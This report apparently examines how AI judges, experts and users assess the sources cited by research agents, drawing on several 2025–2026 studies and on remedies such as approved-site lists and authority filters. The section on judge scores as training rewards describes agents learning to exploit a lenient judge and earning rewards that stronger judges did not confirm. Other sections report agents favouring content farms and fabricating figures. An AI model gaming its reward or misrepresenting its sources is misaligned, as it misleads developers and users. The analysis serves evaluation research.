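Some ties are also reasonable. In one pair of long reports, the only difference was that "admits" had become "admit". Other errors were more serious, such as a swap between two chemical compounds, or a recommendation that matched each traffic model to the wrong kind of congestion. The low percentages are good evidence that a judge's overall score changes little in response to a single fault, but weaker evidence that the judge would fail to recognise the fault if someone pointed it out.

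Wang and colleagues tested that too, by asking judges to score one step of a trajectory or one passage of a report instead of the whole thing. All four judges improved:

| Judge | Whole trajectory | One step | Whole report | One passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
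| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro more than doubled its score on reasoning errors when the test directed it to the part of the document that contained the error. A fault seems to affect the verdict less when a judge grades a long document as a whole. But a developer who doesn't know where the fault is would have to pay for a verdict on every passage, and the accuracy figures don't show how many sound passages the judge would mark down.

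Examining small parts of a report worked better for some errors, but judges noticed drift from the topic more easily when they had the whole report. Weak sources may be easier to catch either way, depending on the problem. A judge might catch one citation to a content farm in a single passage. But if a report relies on ten copies of the same article, each passage may look well supported, and only someone who compares the sources across the report will see the problem.

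None of the 17 types of planted error is the use of a weak source. The nearest ones are about other faults:

| Planted error | Definition | Difference from a weak source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source citation | The source doesn't support the claim paired with it | A content farm may support the claim fully |
| Citation groundedness | The citation is fake, misplaced or unsupportive | The citation to a content farm is real and in the right place |
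| Evidence omission (reasoning) | The agent collected relevant evidence but left it out | The agent may never have opened the better source |
| Result irrelevance | A search returned material outside the scope of the query | A content farm is usually on topic |

Yet Wang and colleagues had come across weak sources in agent reports. Before planting errors, they examined real agent output, with help from a model and human review, to check that their list of errors was realistic. One report on video-editing software gave Adobe Premiere Pro about 35% of the market and Final Cut Pro about 25%. The report is criticised in the notes on this case for relying on LinkedIn posts, blog-style articles, Reddit and product reviews for claims about the market. The researchers had no category for weak sources, so they filed the case under "citation groundedness". Their example of a planted error in that category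 is a swap of two citation numbers, which is a different fault.

The instructions for judging a whole trajectory don't mention source quality either. They cover logical flow, agreement with the retrieved evidence, the density of specific facts and numbers, and how well the answer combines its material. An agent that filled its report with exact market shares from weak pages could do well on all four. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often judges miss weak sources, and its judges are no longer the newest models, but it does show that a good overall score is poor evidence that any particular fault is absent.

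### Eight judges of citations

Judges do better when they are given the cited page and a narrow question. In July 2026, Leung, Lumer and colleagues tested eight models on that task in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They took one long document covering 25 subjects, from calculus to penguins, and altered about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date, reversing cause and effect or linking to a page on the wrong topic. For each of 624 claim-citation pairs, a judge had to decide whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts.

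The results use F1, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct (precision) with the share of good citations that it passed (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge | Relevance F1 | Relevance κ | Support F1 | Support κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
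| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |

The eight judges' F1 scores for relevance ranged from 0.700 to 0.908, but six of them scored lower than a judge that passed every citation would have. The reference labels marked 79.3% of the citations as relevant, so that judge would have a precision of 0.793, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.885. Kappa is more informative here because the same judge would get 0. All eight judges had a kappa above 0, which shows some skill at judging relevance, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa was only half of GPT-5-mini's. On factual support, the differences between the judges were small enough to be chance.

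The judges also differed in leniency. All were stricter than the labels on relevance, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed only 42.9% of citations, while the most lenient judge passed 72.0%. On factual support, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18.3% of good citations and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected 47.0%. Changing the judge could therefore sharply raise or lower an agent's citation score even if the agent stayed the same.

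The judges were very good at catching altered claims, rejecting at least 86% of even the subtlest kinds and nearly all of those that stated the opposite of the truth. When they erred, they usually rejected a good citation. These results are the best evidence here against distrusting AI judges altogether, and they fit Wang and colleagues' finding that judges improve when they examine small parts.

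But Leung and colleagues did not test whether this skill extends to judging a source's authority. None of their 19 kinds of alteration replaced a good source with a poor one that backed the same claim. Under their instructions, a page is relevant if it is on the same topic and offers supporting information, and it supports a claim if the claim's facts, numbers and dates appear on it. A content farm's article on dizziness should pass both checks.

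The results also suggest that using several judges may help less than it seems to. GPT-OSS-120B comes from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, yet they gave the same verdict 93.6% of the time. Their F1 and kappa scores imply that each disagreed with the labels on roughly one decision in six. If two judges are each wrong on about 16% or 17% of decisions but disagree with each other on only 6.4%, they must be wrong together on about 13%, so most of their mistakes were shared. The instructions' wording may explain much of this, since the definition of relevance overlaps with that of support and every judge read the same text. Whatever the cause, agreement between the two judges was a poor sign that they were right. The shared mistakes make it more plausible that judges also favor the same kinds of sources, but they don't prove it, because the judges were assessing only relevance and support.

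### What agreement with people proves

There is evidence that AI judges can match people. Han and colleagues had pairs of experts rate 45 research reports, which took an average of an hour and a half per report. They compared these ratings with the scores of five AI judges that had the detailed rubric and a specialist's notes on what each report should contain. For any two reports on the same task, the judges and the experts agreed on which was better 84% of the time, while the two experts agreed with each other 79% of the time. Sharma and colleagues compared judges with people on individual criteria, counting a partly satisfied criterion as failed, and found F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.76.

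Both results are useful, but they give little evidence of how well AI judges assess sources. In the DEER study, experts gave one mark for overall quality. The researchers compared it with the five writing and analysis scores and left out the part of DEER that rates references. An expert and a judge who both liked a well-argued report and overlooked its sources would count as agreeing. In ResearchRubrics, the agreement figure covers all kinds of criteria together, so a judge could score 0.75 if it were excellent at checking whether a report answers the question but poor at judging its references.

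The experts who rated reports for DEER formed their own opinion of each one. In other studies, a person reads the judge's verdict and reasons and decides whether they are sound, which is an easier test for the judge to pass. If a judge gives a report's sources a high mark because they are "established health websites that support the stated figures", a reviewer who checks the links will probably find that reasonable. To object, the reviewer would have to discover that all the websites took the figure from a clinical trial and left out the dose. That takes fresh research, and nothing in the judge's explanation suggests it is needed.

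Sharma and colleagues worried about the same effect, so they had people write every rubric criterion from scratch. Reviewers who only check a model's draft may stay too close to it.

Leung and colleagues' reference labels show why the problem is hard to settle afterwards. A council of six AI judges proposed the labels, and a human reviewer checked all 1,248 decisions. The reviewer confirmed the 870 on which the council was unanimous. On the other 378, where the judges' disagreement signalled difficulty, no single judge reliably matched the reviewer. Individual judges' agreement with the reviewer ranged from 38% to 85% on relevance and from 43% to 67% on support. The unanimous decisions may simply have been the easy ones, but the data also fit the possibility that the reviewer would have overturned some of them if one judge had dissented.

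An AI judge can also agree with people often because the test contains few errors to find. In one of DEER's samples, people marked 82 claims as supported by their sources and only 5 as unsupported. A judge that approved every claim would have agreed with them 94% of the time, while the cheaper set-up that Han and colleagues chose for the benchmark agreed 77% of the time. They recognised the problem and added false claims to the sample, so a judge that approves everything does badly on it. High agreement can hide failures on weak sources in the same way. If 40 of a judge's 1,000 decisions concern a weak source and it gets only those 40 wrong, it is still right 96% of the time.

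### When the judge's score becomes the reward

A judge that misses weak sources can lead developers to overrate an agent. If they also use the judge to train the agent, its errors can affect how the agent behaves. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, receives a score called a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. A simple program can check the answer to a sum but not a research report. Leung and colleagues describe how developers now use rubrics for such tasks, with an AI judge's combined verdict as the reward.

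Citations have been part of such rewards for years. WebGPT, an early system that searched the web, learned from people's preferences between cited answers. A later project used a separate model's verdict on whether a quotation supported a claim. Wang and colleagues list several recent projects that use judges to train agents' search behaviour, reasoning or citations. Some of the trajectories in their test came from DR Tulu, a research agent whose rubrics changed during training.

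When an agent is trained on the judge's scores, the effect of averaging depends on how the reward is calculated. In the earlier illustration, the report passed with an average of 0.80 despite a source score of 0.30. If the reward is the average itself, raising the source score to 0.80 adds 0.10, while perfecting the other four criteria, which are already near their maximum, adds only 0.06 in total. The agent then has a good reason to find better sources. If the reward is only a pass or a fail, the agent gets the same reward with either source score and has no reason to change.

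No way of combining scores helps when the judge can't tell a good source from a bad one. Suppose it gives a clinical trial and a content farm's article the same mark for source quality. The other criteria then decide which one the agent learns to prefer, and they may favour the article because it is easier to cite without a mistake. If the article scores even slightly higher, training over thousands of attempts would make the agent choose such pages more often.

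A judge's consistent mistakes do more harm than its random ones, which tend to cancel out over many attempts. Leung and colleagues warn that a judge that accepts bad citations teaches an agent to exploit its leniency, while one that rejects good citations may teach it to cite less or hedge more. They also point to research in which agents trained with a weak judge earned higher rewards, but a panel of stronger judges did not confirm the improvement.

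This is still a prediction about source selection. Leung and colleagues measured the judges' biases but did not use the judges to train an agent, and the earlier work they review on citation rewards concerns whether sources support claims. They mention no measurement of how a rubric reward changes the kinds of pages an agent cites. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same agent, one with a reward for source quality and one without, and have people classify the sources each copy uses without knowing which copy used them.

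## What human reviewers catch, and what they miss

Anthropic's testers noticed that its agents kept choosing content farms, although an AI judge was also grading source quality. People have some advantages over such a judge because they can open the links, know which sources specialists rely on, notice when one is missing, and remember a poor site from the last report they read, though most reviewers do only some of this.

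No study in this section gave the same weakly sourced reports to people and AI judges to compare whether they noticed the weak sources. The best evidence on weak sources comes from specialists who checked a few answers in their own field and described what they found. The experiments were larger but measured related skills, such as deciding whether a page supports a claim.

### An update that never happened

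Lily Ray works in search engine optimisation, where people closely follow Google's "core updates", its broad changes to how it ranks pages. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), she recounts asking Perplexity for the latest news in her field in 2025. It answered that Google had just released a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", but no such update existed.

Ray knew the update wasn't real before she opened a link. Google had not named a core update in years, and it already used the name "Perspectives" for a feature of its results pages. A real update would also have brought her many messages, and she had none. When she opened the two pages that Perplexity cited, she found AI-generated posts on search-optimisation agencies' blogs, full of invented details about the update.

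If Perplexity copied the posts accurately, a citation check would have passed its answer, because both posts described the update. An AI judge with a source-quality criterion might have done better, but an agency that works on search rankings looks like a reasonable source on them. A web search for evidence might not have helped either. The story had spread to other sites, so the search would have found several pages that described the update and probably none that denied it, since few people write articles about things that didn't happen.

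Looking at a page isn't always enough to tell that it's wrong. One of Ray's clients sent her false information about search from a similar AI-generated blog without realizing it was false. But some pages contain clues that a careful reader could spot without Ray's expertise. During a real Google update in March 2026, she found AI-generated articles about its "winners and losers" that didn't name a single website and were published before Google had finished rolling the update out.

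Software can sometimes use the same kind of evidence as Ray. In January 2026 she deliberately published a false article on her own blog about another Google update. The article claimed that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews were repeating the story as fact. ChatGPT repeated it too, but added that it didn't match Google's official communications, where a real update would have appeared.

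### Following a number to its source

Two reviews from February 2025 examined a full research agent, OpenAI's deep research, in its first month. In *The Deep Research problem*, the analyst Benedict Evans checked the sample report on smartphones that OpenAI had put on its product page. The report cited Statcounter and Statista for its table of adoption figures, and Evans objected to both sources before checking any of the numbers. Statcounter measures web traffic, which overstates the share of iPhones because their owners use them more. Statista republishes other organisations' data and works to rank highly in search results.

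Evans then traced the figures for Japan:

| Origin of the figure | Android | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample report | 31% | 69% |
| Kantar, the research firm behind Statista's figure | 63% | 36% |
| A Japanese regulator's survey | 53% | 47% |

Evans treats "is that what those sources say" and "are they right" as very different questions. A citation check covers only the first, and it should have caught this mistake, because Statista's numbers were almost the reverse of the agent's and Statcounter hadn't shown 69% for at least a year. But if the agent had copied Statista correctly, it would have passed the check and still put Android ten points above the regulator's figure.

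Evans also doubted Kantar's figures because they moved by up to 20 points from month to month, and the mix of phones people already own doesn't normally change that fast. A reviewer who didn't know this would have no reason to doubt the figures, and one who did would still need to find the regulator's survey to settle the question.

FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) presents a similar review by a research company. FutureSearch gave the agent six tasks for which it already knew the correct answers, and concluded that the agent frequently chose company blogs or SEO spam over authoritative sources. Four of the tasks had a short answer:

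| Question | Agent's answer | Correct answer | What FutureSearch saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reported score on Cybench, a test of AI agents | 17.5% | 34.5% | The agent preferred a figure that several sources repeated to the newest one |
| UK excess deaths per million by the end of 2023 | 2,730 | 3,473 | It extrapolated from old data and looked for confirmation on sites such as Reddit |
| Origin of a widely cited projection of cybercrime costs | Statista | Cybersecurity Ventures | It found the original PDF but credited Statista |
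| World market for alternative meat in 2023 | $7.2 billion | $6.4 billion | It reported reading the Good Food Institute's report but used a weaker source |

In the cybercrime and meat cases, the agent had found the better source but still relied on or credited a weaker one. A reader with only the finished report would have seen a plausible answer. FutureSearch could see the error because it already had the right answer.

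FutureSearch published these cases as "strange failures", so they don't show how often the agent went wrong. They also support its complaint about sources less fully than its summary suggests, because they mention Reddit, Statista and an unnamed low-quality source but no particular company blog or spam site. Still, Evans, working on a different subject, also found the agent relying on Statista, which makes it less likely that either review describes a fluke.

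### Missing sources and recurring ones

FutureSearch also asked for a table of products from Check Point, a security company, and the types of cyberattack they relate to. The agent listed 34 of 45 possible products and got 118 of the table's 170 cells right, or 69%. At five cells per product, a complete table would have had 225 cells, and the agent got only 52% of those right. A judge without a product list would see a long, tidy table and could grade only what was in it.

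Missing sources are just as hard to see, and noticing them takes close knowledge of the subject.

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of knowledge with NASA scientists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. They built a system that answered questions from papers the scientists had written. The system had no web sources to choose from, so the study covers gaps in answers rather than poor searching.

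One answer described the testing of a microphone array. A developer of language software noted that crucial information was missing, but a scientist could identify it as the main test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons. Ten other scientists reviewed answers about their own papers, where they were best placed to notice omissions, and eight pointed out without prompting that an answer had missed the main point.

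A reviewer who reads many reports may also notice the same weak site repeatedly. A Statista citation that looks like a small lapse in one report suggests a problem with how the agent searches if it appears in every report. Anthropic's testers described such a pattern when they said the agents "consistently" chose content farms. A judge that grades one report per call can't detect this pattern, however well it grades each report, and neither can a person who reads only one report from an agent. None of the experiments here measured how much noticing repeated sources helps human reviewers.

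### Experts and judges on the same reports

Hwang and colleagues compared human and AI judges on computer science reports written by research agents. They examined citation support and answer quality, but not whether the sources were good enough to use.

In one experiment, 15 researchers in AI and language technology assessed 80 claims. They saw each claim with its citations and excerpts from the cited sources, and were told to call it fully supported only if the sources backed every part of it. The AI judge agreed with them on 69% of claims and 75% of citations. When they disagreed about a claim, the judge was more lenient 85% of the time, or in about 21 of 25 disagreements if each claim had one reviewer.

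This leniency may depend on the judge and its instructions, because the judges that Leung and colleagues tested mostly made the opposite error, rejecting good citations. Some of the disagreement came from one agent, Elicit, whose claims confused the researchers. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 75% on claims and 81% on citations.

Strict readers are most useful when an agent cites a good source for more than it supports. If a report cites the blood-pressure trial for the 12% dizziness rate without mentioning the dose, a strict reader will object, while a lenient judge may accept it. But strictness doesn't help when the report cites one of the ten copied articles.

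Hwang and colleagues also varied how well the reviewers knew the subject. Four "near-experts" each chose five existing questions that were in or close to their field. Five "deep experts", including the same four people, each wrote five new questions on a topic they knew intimately. The table shows how often the judge and the expert gave the same verdict on a pair of reports, which could be a tie:

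| Basis of the comparison | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Share of claims with full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Share of citations that support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance of the report's passages | 43.3% | 54.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. The overall preferences fit that conclusion, but the gap of about eight points could easily be chance, because one group had only 60 pairs and the other 75. On relevance, the judge was closer to the deep experts.

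A follow-up gives better evidence that deep knowledge changes how people review. The experts re-examined 151 cases where they had disagreed with the judge about a passage's relevance, and they could often read the judge's reasons. They insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time, whether they were reviewing as deep experts or near-experts. In the remaining cases, they switched to the judge's answer more often as near-experts and called the difference subjective more often as deep experts. A reviewer who sees the judge's verdict may therefore adopt it, especially outside their own specialty.

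### The question on the form

A journalist or consultant may recognise a weak source, but the results will include that judgement only if the review form has a place for it.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of AI answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which are chat assistants, not research agents. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers, more than for any other criterion. Gemini had the highest share, at 72%, followed by ChatGPT at 24% and Copilot and Perplexity at 15% each.

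However, reviewers judged whether the cited source supported the claims, so the 31% mostly measures citation support. It also includes answers with no source. The study couldn't have measured a free choice of sources, because each prompt told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

The journalists' comments reveal more about source quality than their ratings do. When Radio France asked Gemini about a gesture Elon Musk made at Donald Trump's inauguration rally, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment, "Charline Explodes the Facts", and presented its jokes as reporting. The link went to a Telegraph video that contained none of the quoted material. A citation check would have caught that error, but it would have passed the citation if the link had been right and the quotation exact. A judge that relied on the publisher's reputation would probably have approved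 the source too, since Radio France is a respected public broadcaster. The Radio France reviewer knew the programme and called its use as a source a "big problem".

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, tested three research agents on 70 tasks. A former management consultant graded each of the 210 responses, and a second expert reviewed the grades and checked whether the cited sources existed and supported the claims. On a task about delivery riders in India, Claude Opus 4.6 cited a Chinese data sheet for an electronic component and two programming questions on Stack Overflow, none of which were among the sources the task allowed.

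All three links led to real pages, so a test that only checked whether the links worked would have passed them. But a judge that read the pages should have rejected them immediately. Catching this error takes diligence more than expertise, and Asthana and colleagues recommend automatically checking what kind of site each citation comes from.

An AI model also sorted the consultants' written reasons into eight kinds of failure. It found fabricated data in 81 of the 210 responses and hallucinated citations in 23. None of the eight was for sources too weak to support their claims. If a consultant commented that a market figure came from a poor website, the totals would either omit the complaint or count it under another heading.

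### Citations that nobody checks

The ten NASA scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study were exacting about numbers, equations and technical terms, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. Others found wrong citations by accident. For example, one noticed errors in their own name.

In the second part of each session, the scientists worked through a list of 34 questions about specific kinds of error. The table shows how many of the ten identified each error in each part:

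| Error | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Missing references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Missed main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |

The list helped the scientists most with citations, which they had mostly ignored, and barely helped with errors they were already catching. The paper's text names only five scientists, not eight, who found invented citation details with the list, but that is still a large increase. No comparison group took a second look without the list, so extra time may explain part of the gain. The scientists also found 34 questions tiring. In *Time to REFLECT*, AI judges likewise caught more errors when asked to score a single step or passage. The citation errors in the scientists' review were invented details, not weak sources, but a reviewer who never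 looks at the citations will miss both.

Ordinary users check even less. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a Google search on the answer's text, while others got random links that belonged to other people's questions.

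Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random links, although they trusted random links less than relevant ones. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and a "check" meant hovering over a citation to see the web address.

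When people had checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Glancing at an absurd address may have been enough to cancel the benefit of a citation. But the people who checked may have been more sceptical to begin with, so checking may not have caused the lower trust. A content farm's address usually matches the subject, so this kind of check would miss it.

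Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied what users prefer when they compare two answers. They collected more than 12,000 votes on pairs of anonymous answers from chat models with search, and fitted a formula of this form:

log-odds that A beats B = difference in the models' strength + *β* × difference in a feature

A positive *β* means that users tended to prefer the answer with more of a given feature, such as citations. For the number of citations, measured on a normalised scale, *β* was 0.209, so between two equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead would win about 55% of the time.

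Miroyan and colleagues then used an AI model to label citations in about 800 conversations. Users seem to have rewarded citations that supported the claim and irrelevant ones almost equally (*β* = 0.29 and 0.27, each corresponding to winning about 57% of the time). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Users also slightly favoured answers that cited social media or community platforms such as Substack, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia.

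These findings are correlations. Users also liked longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind, so length may explain some of the apparent preference for irrelevant citations. The effect of the number of citations is also uncertain, since Ding and colleagues found no difference between one citation and five. But their answers had at most three sentences, and a reader may need only one link for an answer that short. Neither study tested research agents, but user votes seem to be a poor test of their sources too, because a long report has even more links to check.

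### Disagreement, time and money

Experts often disagree with each other too. In Hwang and colleagues' main experiment, experts ranked three reports on the same question and could declare ties. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, and two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of 600 pairs.

That figure overstates the conflict, because it counts a pair as a disagreement when only one expert declares a tie. Hwang and colleagues write that giving such cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9%. But half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most (55 plus half of the remaining 45), so they may have given full credit. If so, the experts preferred opposite reports in about 17% of pairs.

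The experts also valued different things. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs when the researchers kept only two agents of clearly different quality, but on 55.3% when they kept two good agents of similar quality. An overall ranking is therefore a poor way to learn about sources, because an expert may notice a weak source and forgive it, or may prefer the better-sourced report for its prose.

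Experts took an average of 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports. They took 90 minutes when they also rated relevance and coverage and checked five to eight claims in each report. At their average pay of $31 an hour, each comparison cost about $25 per expert for the ranking alone, or $47 with the ratings and checks. The main experiment had 200 comparisons with two experts each, so the rankings alone would have taken roughly 317 hours and cost about $9,800.

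Even 90 minutes leaves little time to trace sources. Evans followed one row of one table back to its origin and said that if he had to check every number, the agent hadn't saved him any time.

### Who should review, and how

People who work on a subject can best judge whether a source is suitable or a better one is missing. Ideally they should also write the question, as Hwang and colleagues' deep experts did. Less specialised reviewers can decide whether a page supports a claim, and AI judges already do much of this checking.

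A reviewer doesn't need special knowledge if someone has already identified the right source. Columbia Journalism Review gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article. The testers knew each original, so they could tell when a tool cited a syndicated copy. This method works only for questions with one clearly correct source.

Reviewers also need explicit questions about sources, because even experienced scientists didn't check citations until a list reminded them. A short list should be less tiring than 34 questions. It could cover where the facts on the cited page came from, whether an important source is missing and which source the reviewer would have used. Reviewers should record their answers separately from any overall score and before they see a judge's verdict.

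When time is limited, it makes more sense to trace a few important claims to their origin than to glance at every link. None of these studies measured how long tracing takes, but a reviewer who spent the full 90 minutes on one report instead of three would have perhaps ten minutes for each of five or six claims after reading it. A reviewer who was given several reports by one agent on related questions would also more easily notice sites that the agent cites repeatedly.

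Asking reviewers to name a better source also makes their disagreements easier to settle. Two experts may never agree on whether a health website is good enough to cite for how often a drug causes a side effect. But if one of them names the clinical trial, the other can open it and see that the rate at the usual dose is 5%.

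## Ways to make agents choose better sources

Developers can change an agent's instructions, the sites it may search, the way it ranks what it finds, or its training. They can also leave the agent unchanged and put a warning beside its citations. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies on research agents. Most of the measurements in this section come from simpler systems that retrieve passages and answer a short question, and the companies that sell research agents describe their fixes without giving numbers.

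An invented case makes the remedies easier to compare. A user asks a research agent whether the default setting of an encryption program is still safe, and three pages offer an answer:

- The program's designer writes on her personal blog that she found a flaw last year and that users should change the default.
- A government security agency recommends the default on a page it wrote in 2021 and has not revised.
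- A content farm that calls itself an institute for data security has copied the agency's advice, added a list of references and put today's date on it.

The agent should rely on the blog, recognise that the government page is out of date and ignore the institute. A rule based on each site's reputation does roughly the opposite. The DREAM benchmark's scale for rating websites, which Ben Avraham and colleagues apply to finished reports, gives government agencies 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, general commercial sites 4 to 6, and social media and "unverified blogs" 1 to 3. The outdated page gets the top score and the blog probably gets one of the lowest. The institute scores somewhere between them, or higher if the judge trusts its name. DREAM also reduces each address to its root domain, so if the designer writes on a shared platform such as Substack, the judge rates the platform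 instead of the blog.

### Instructions before and during the search

The example prompt that Anthropic published for its subagents tells them to evaluate the sources in their search results carefully and not to take what they read at face value. It then lists signs of a problematic source:

- news aggregators instead of the original source
- false authority
- passive voice combined with unnamed sources
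- general qualifiers without specifics
- unconfirmed reports
- marketing language, spin or speculation
- misleading or cherry-picked data

A subagent that finds a problem should flag it to the lead agent instead of presenting everything as established fact. This precaution makes sense when the lead agent sees only condensed notes.

Most of these signs are in a page's wording, so a content farm that writes plainly and gives exact figures will show few of them. "False authority" describes the fake institute, but the prompt doesn't explain how to detect it, and the list doesn't mention a page's age. The prompt also leaves little room for checking, since a subagent should normally make five to ten tool calls and each attempt to trace a claim to its origin uses some of them.

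In the same prompt, Anthropic tells subagents never to use a tool called "evaluate_source_quality" because it is broken. Anthropic may have tried a separate tool for judging sources before it relied on written instructions. It says the instructions helped but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents stopped choosing content farms or just chose them less often.

OpenAI's approach can act earlier, before the agent's first search. In ChatGPT's deep research, a separate model rewrites the user's request into a fuller brief, which can influence the agent's queries as well as its choice among the results. In the sample instructions it publishes for the rewriting step, OpenAI favours official or primary websites over "aggregator sites or SEO-heavy blogs" for products and travel, and the original paper over surveys and summaries for science. Developers who use OpenAI's API get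 this step only if they build it themselves.

Official sources are not always reliable, though. A manufacturer's page is the primary source for a battery's rated capacity, but the manufacturer benefits if people think the battery lasts longer than it does. On the encryption question, an agent that prefers official sites to blogs could choose the outdated government page.

A good test of an instruction changes only the instruction. In April 2026, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* did this by putting 287 questions to Gemini 3 Pro twice, once with a list of trusted websites in the prompt and once without it. It classified every citation as on or off the list. According to the paper, this measures whether the model complies with the list, not whether its sources are trustworthy. If the list contained the government agency and not the designer's blog,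 a model could comply perfectly and still give the user dangerous advice.

### Limiting where the agent can look

A list of sources has more effect when the software enforces it. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes two settings for users who enter a list of websites. By default, the agent can use only those sites. If the user turns on "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search", the agent prioritizes the listed sites but can still use the rest of the web.

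The strict setting blocks every content farm that isn't on the list, including ones nobody has identified yet. It also blocks the designer's blog unless the user has added it, and a user who knows to add it has already done the hardest part of the search. The strict setting therefore suits a lawyer who wants only statutes and court decisions better than someone new to a subject. The looser setting lets the agent find both the blog and the fake institute. OpenAI doesn't specify how much extra weight the listed sites get, so a user can't predict when the agent will choose a good unlisted page over a listed one. Neither setting helps with the government page, because listing a site includes all its pages, however old they are.

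Building a broad list of approved sources requires many decisions about which institutions to trust. For a test of automated fact-checkers in Japan, *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) compiled 1,397 approved domains. Some came from categories of web address that the Japanese registry issues only to verified organisations, such as government bodies, universities and companies. The list also included the sites of 73 newspaper association members, the sites of 1,029 companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and 322 sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly on politics, disasters and similar subjects.

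These publishers are accountable, but they may not suit a given question. The list automatically includes a publicly traded company's sales page, while an expert's blog would need repeated citations on the right Wikipedia pages. The researchers also excluded all PDFs, so a research agent using the list would miss many of the academic papers that Anthropic's testers wanted. They built the list for users in Japan, and another country would need its own.

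Restricting an agent to a list of approved websites can make it miss information, and a test can easily overlook this. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) compared Perplexity's models with and without a restriction to websites that publish medical guidelines. The 130 questions came from the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology, so the answers were in guidelines to begin with. This is a fair test for a doctor who wants to know what the guidelines recommend, but it can't measure how often a restricted model would miss something that only an unlisted page contains.

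A specialist database goes further by replacing the open web with sources that somebody has already selected. OpenEvidence, for example, answers medical questions from the biomedical literature, and ChatGPT's deep research can connect to some industry data services. *Performance of large language models as an information resource* compared OpenEvidence with general chatbots on 15 clinicians' questions about a hormonal disorder. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which system had written each answer, rated all 15 of OpenEvidence's answers as accurate, compared with 93% for ChatGPT 4.0 and 80% for Gemini. With 15 questions, the gap between OpenEvidence and ChatGPT is one answer. The systems also ran on different models, so the database may not explain the difference.

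There is better evidence that the collection an agent searches matters in general. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a controlled study of how to train search agents, found that giving them a more complete collection of documents improved performance more than the choice of training algorithm did. That supports investing in what an agent can search, but a narrow database makes the collection less complete. A database of academic papers on encryption would exclude the fake institute and the outdated government page, but also the blog with the right answer.

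### Ranking pages by reputation or track record

A system can also retrieve all the pages and then favour those from better sources, instead of excluding any. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, tested a simple version of this on 120 yes-or-no questions about subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each. A language model scored the pages, the system kept only the few highest-scoring ones, and the model answered from those. The researchers compared scoring by relevance to the question, by usefulness for answering it, and by the authority of the source, which the model judged from the web address alone.

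Filtering by authority gave the most accurate answers with all five models, whether the system kept one page, three or five. With Qwen3-14B and one page, accuracy was 58.3% without filtering, 76.7% with the authority filter, 60.0% with the usefulness filter and 51.7% with the relevance filter. Four of the five models did worse with a relevance filter than with no filter. Content farms write to match common questions, so a relevance filter can increase their share of the pages kept.

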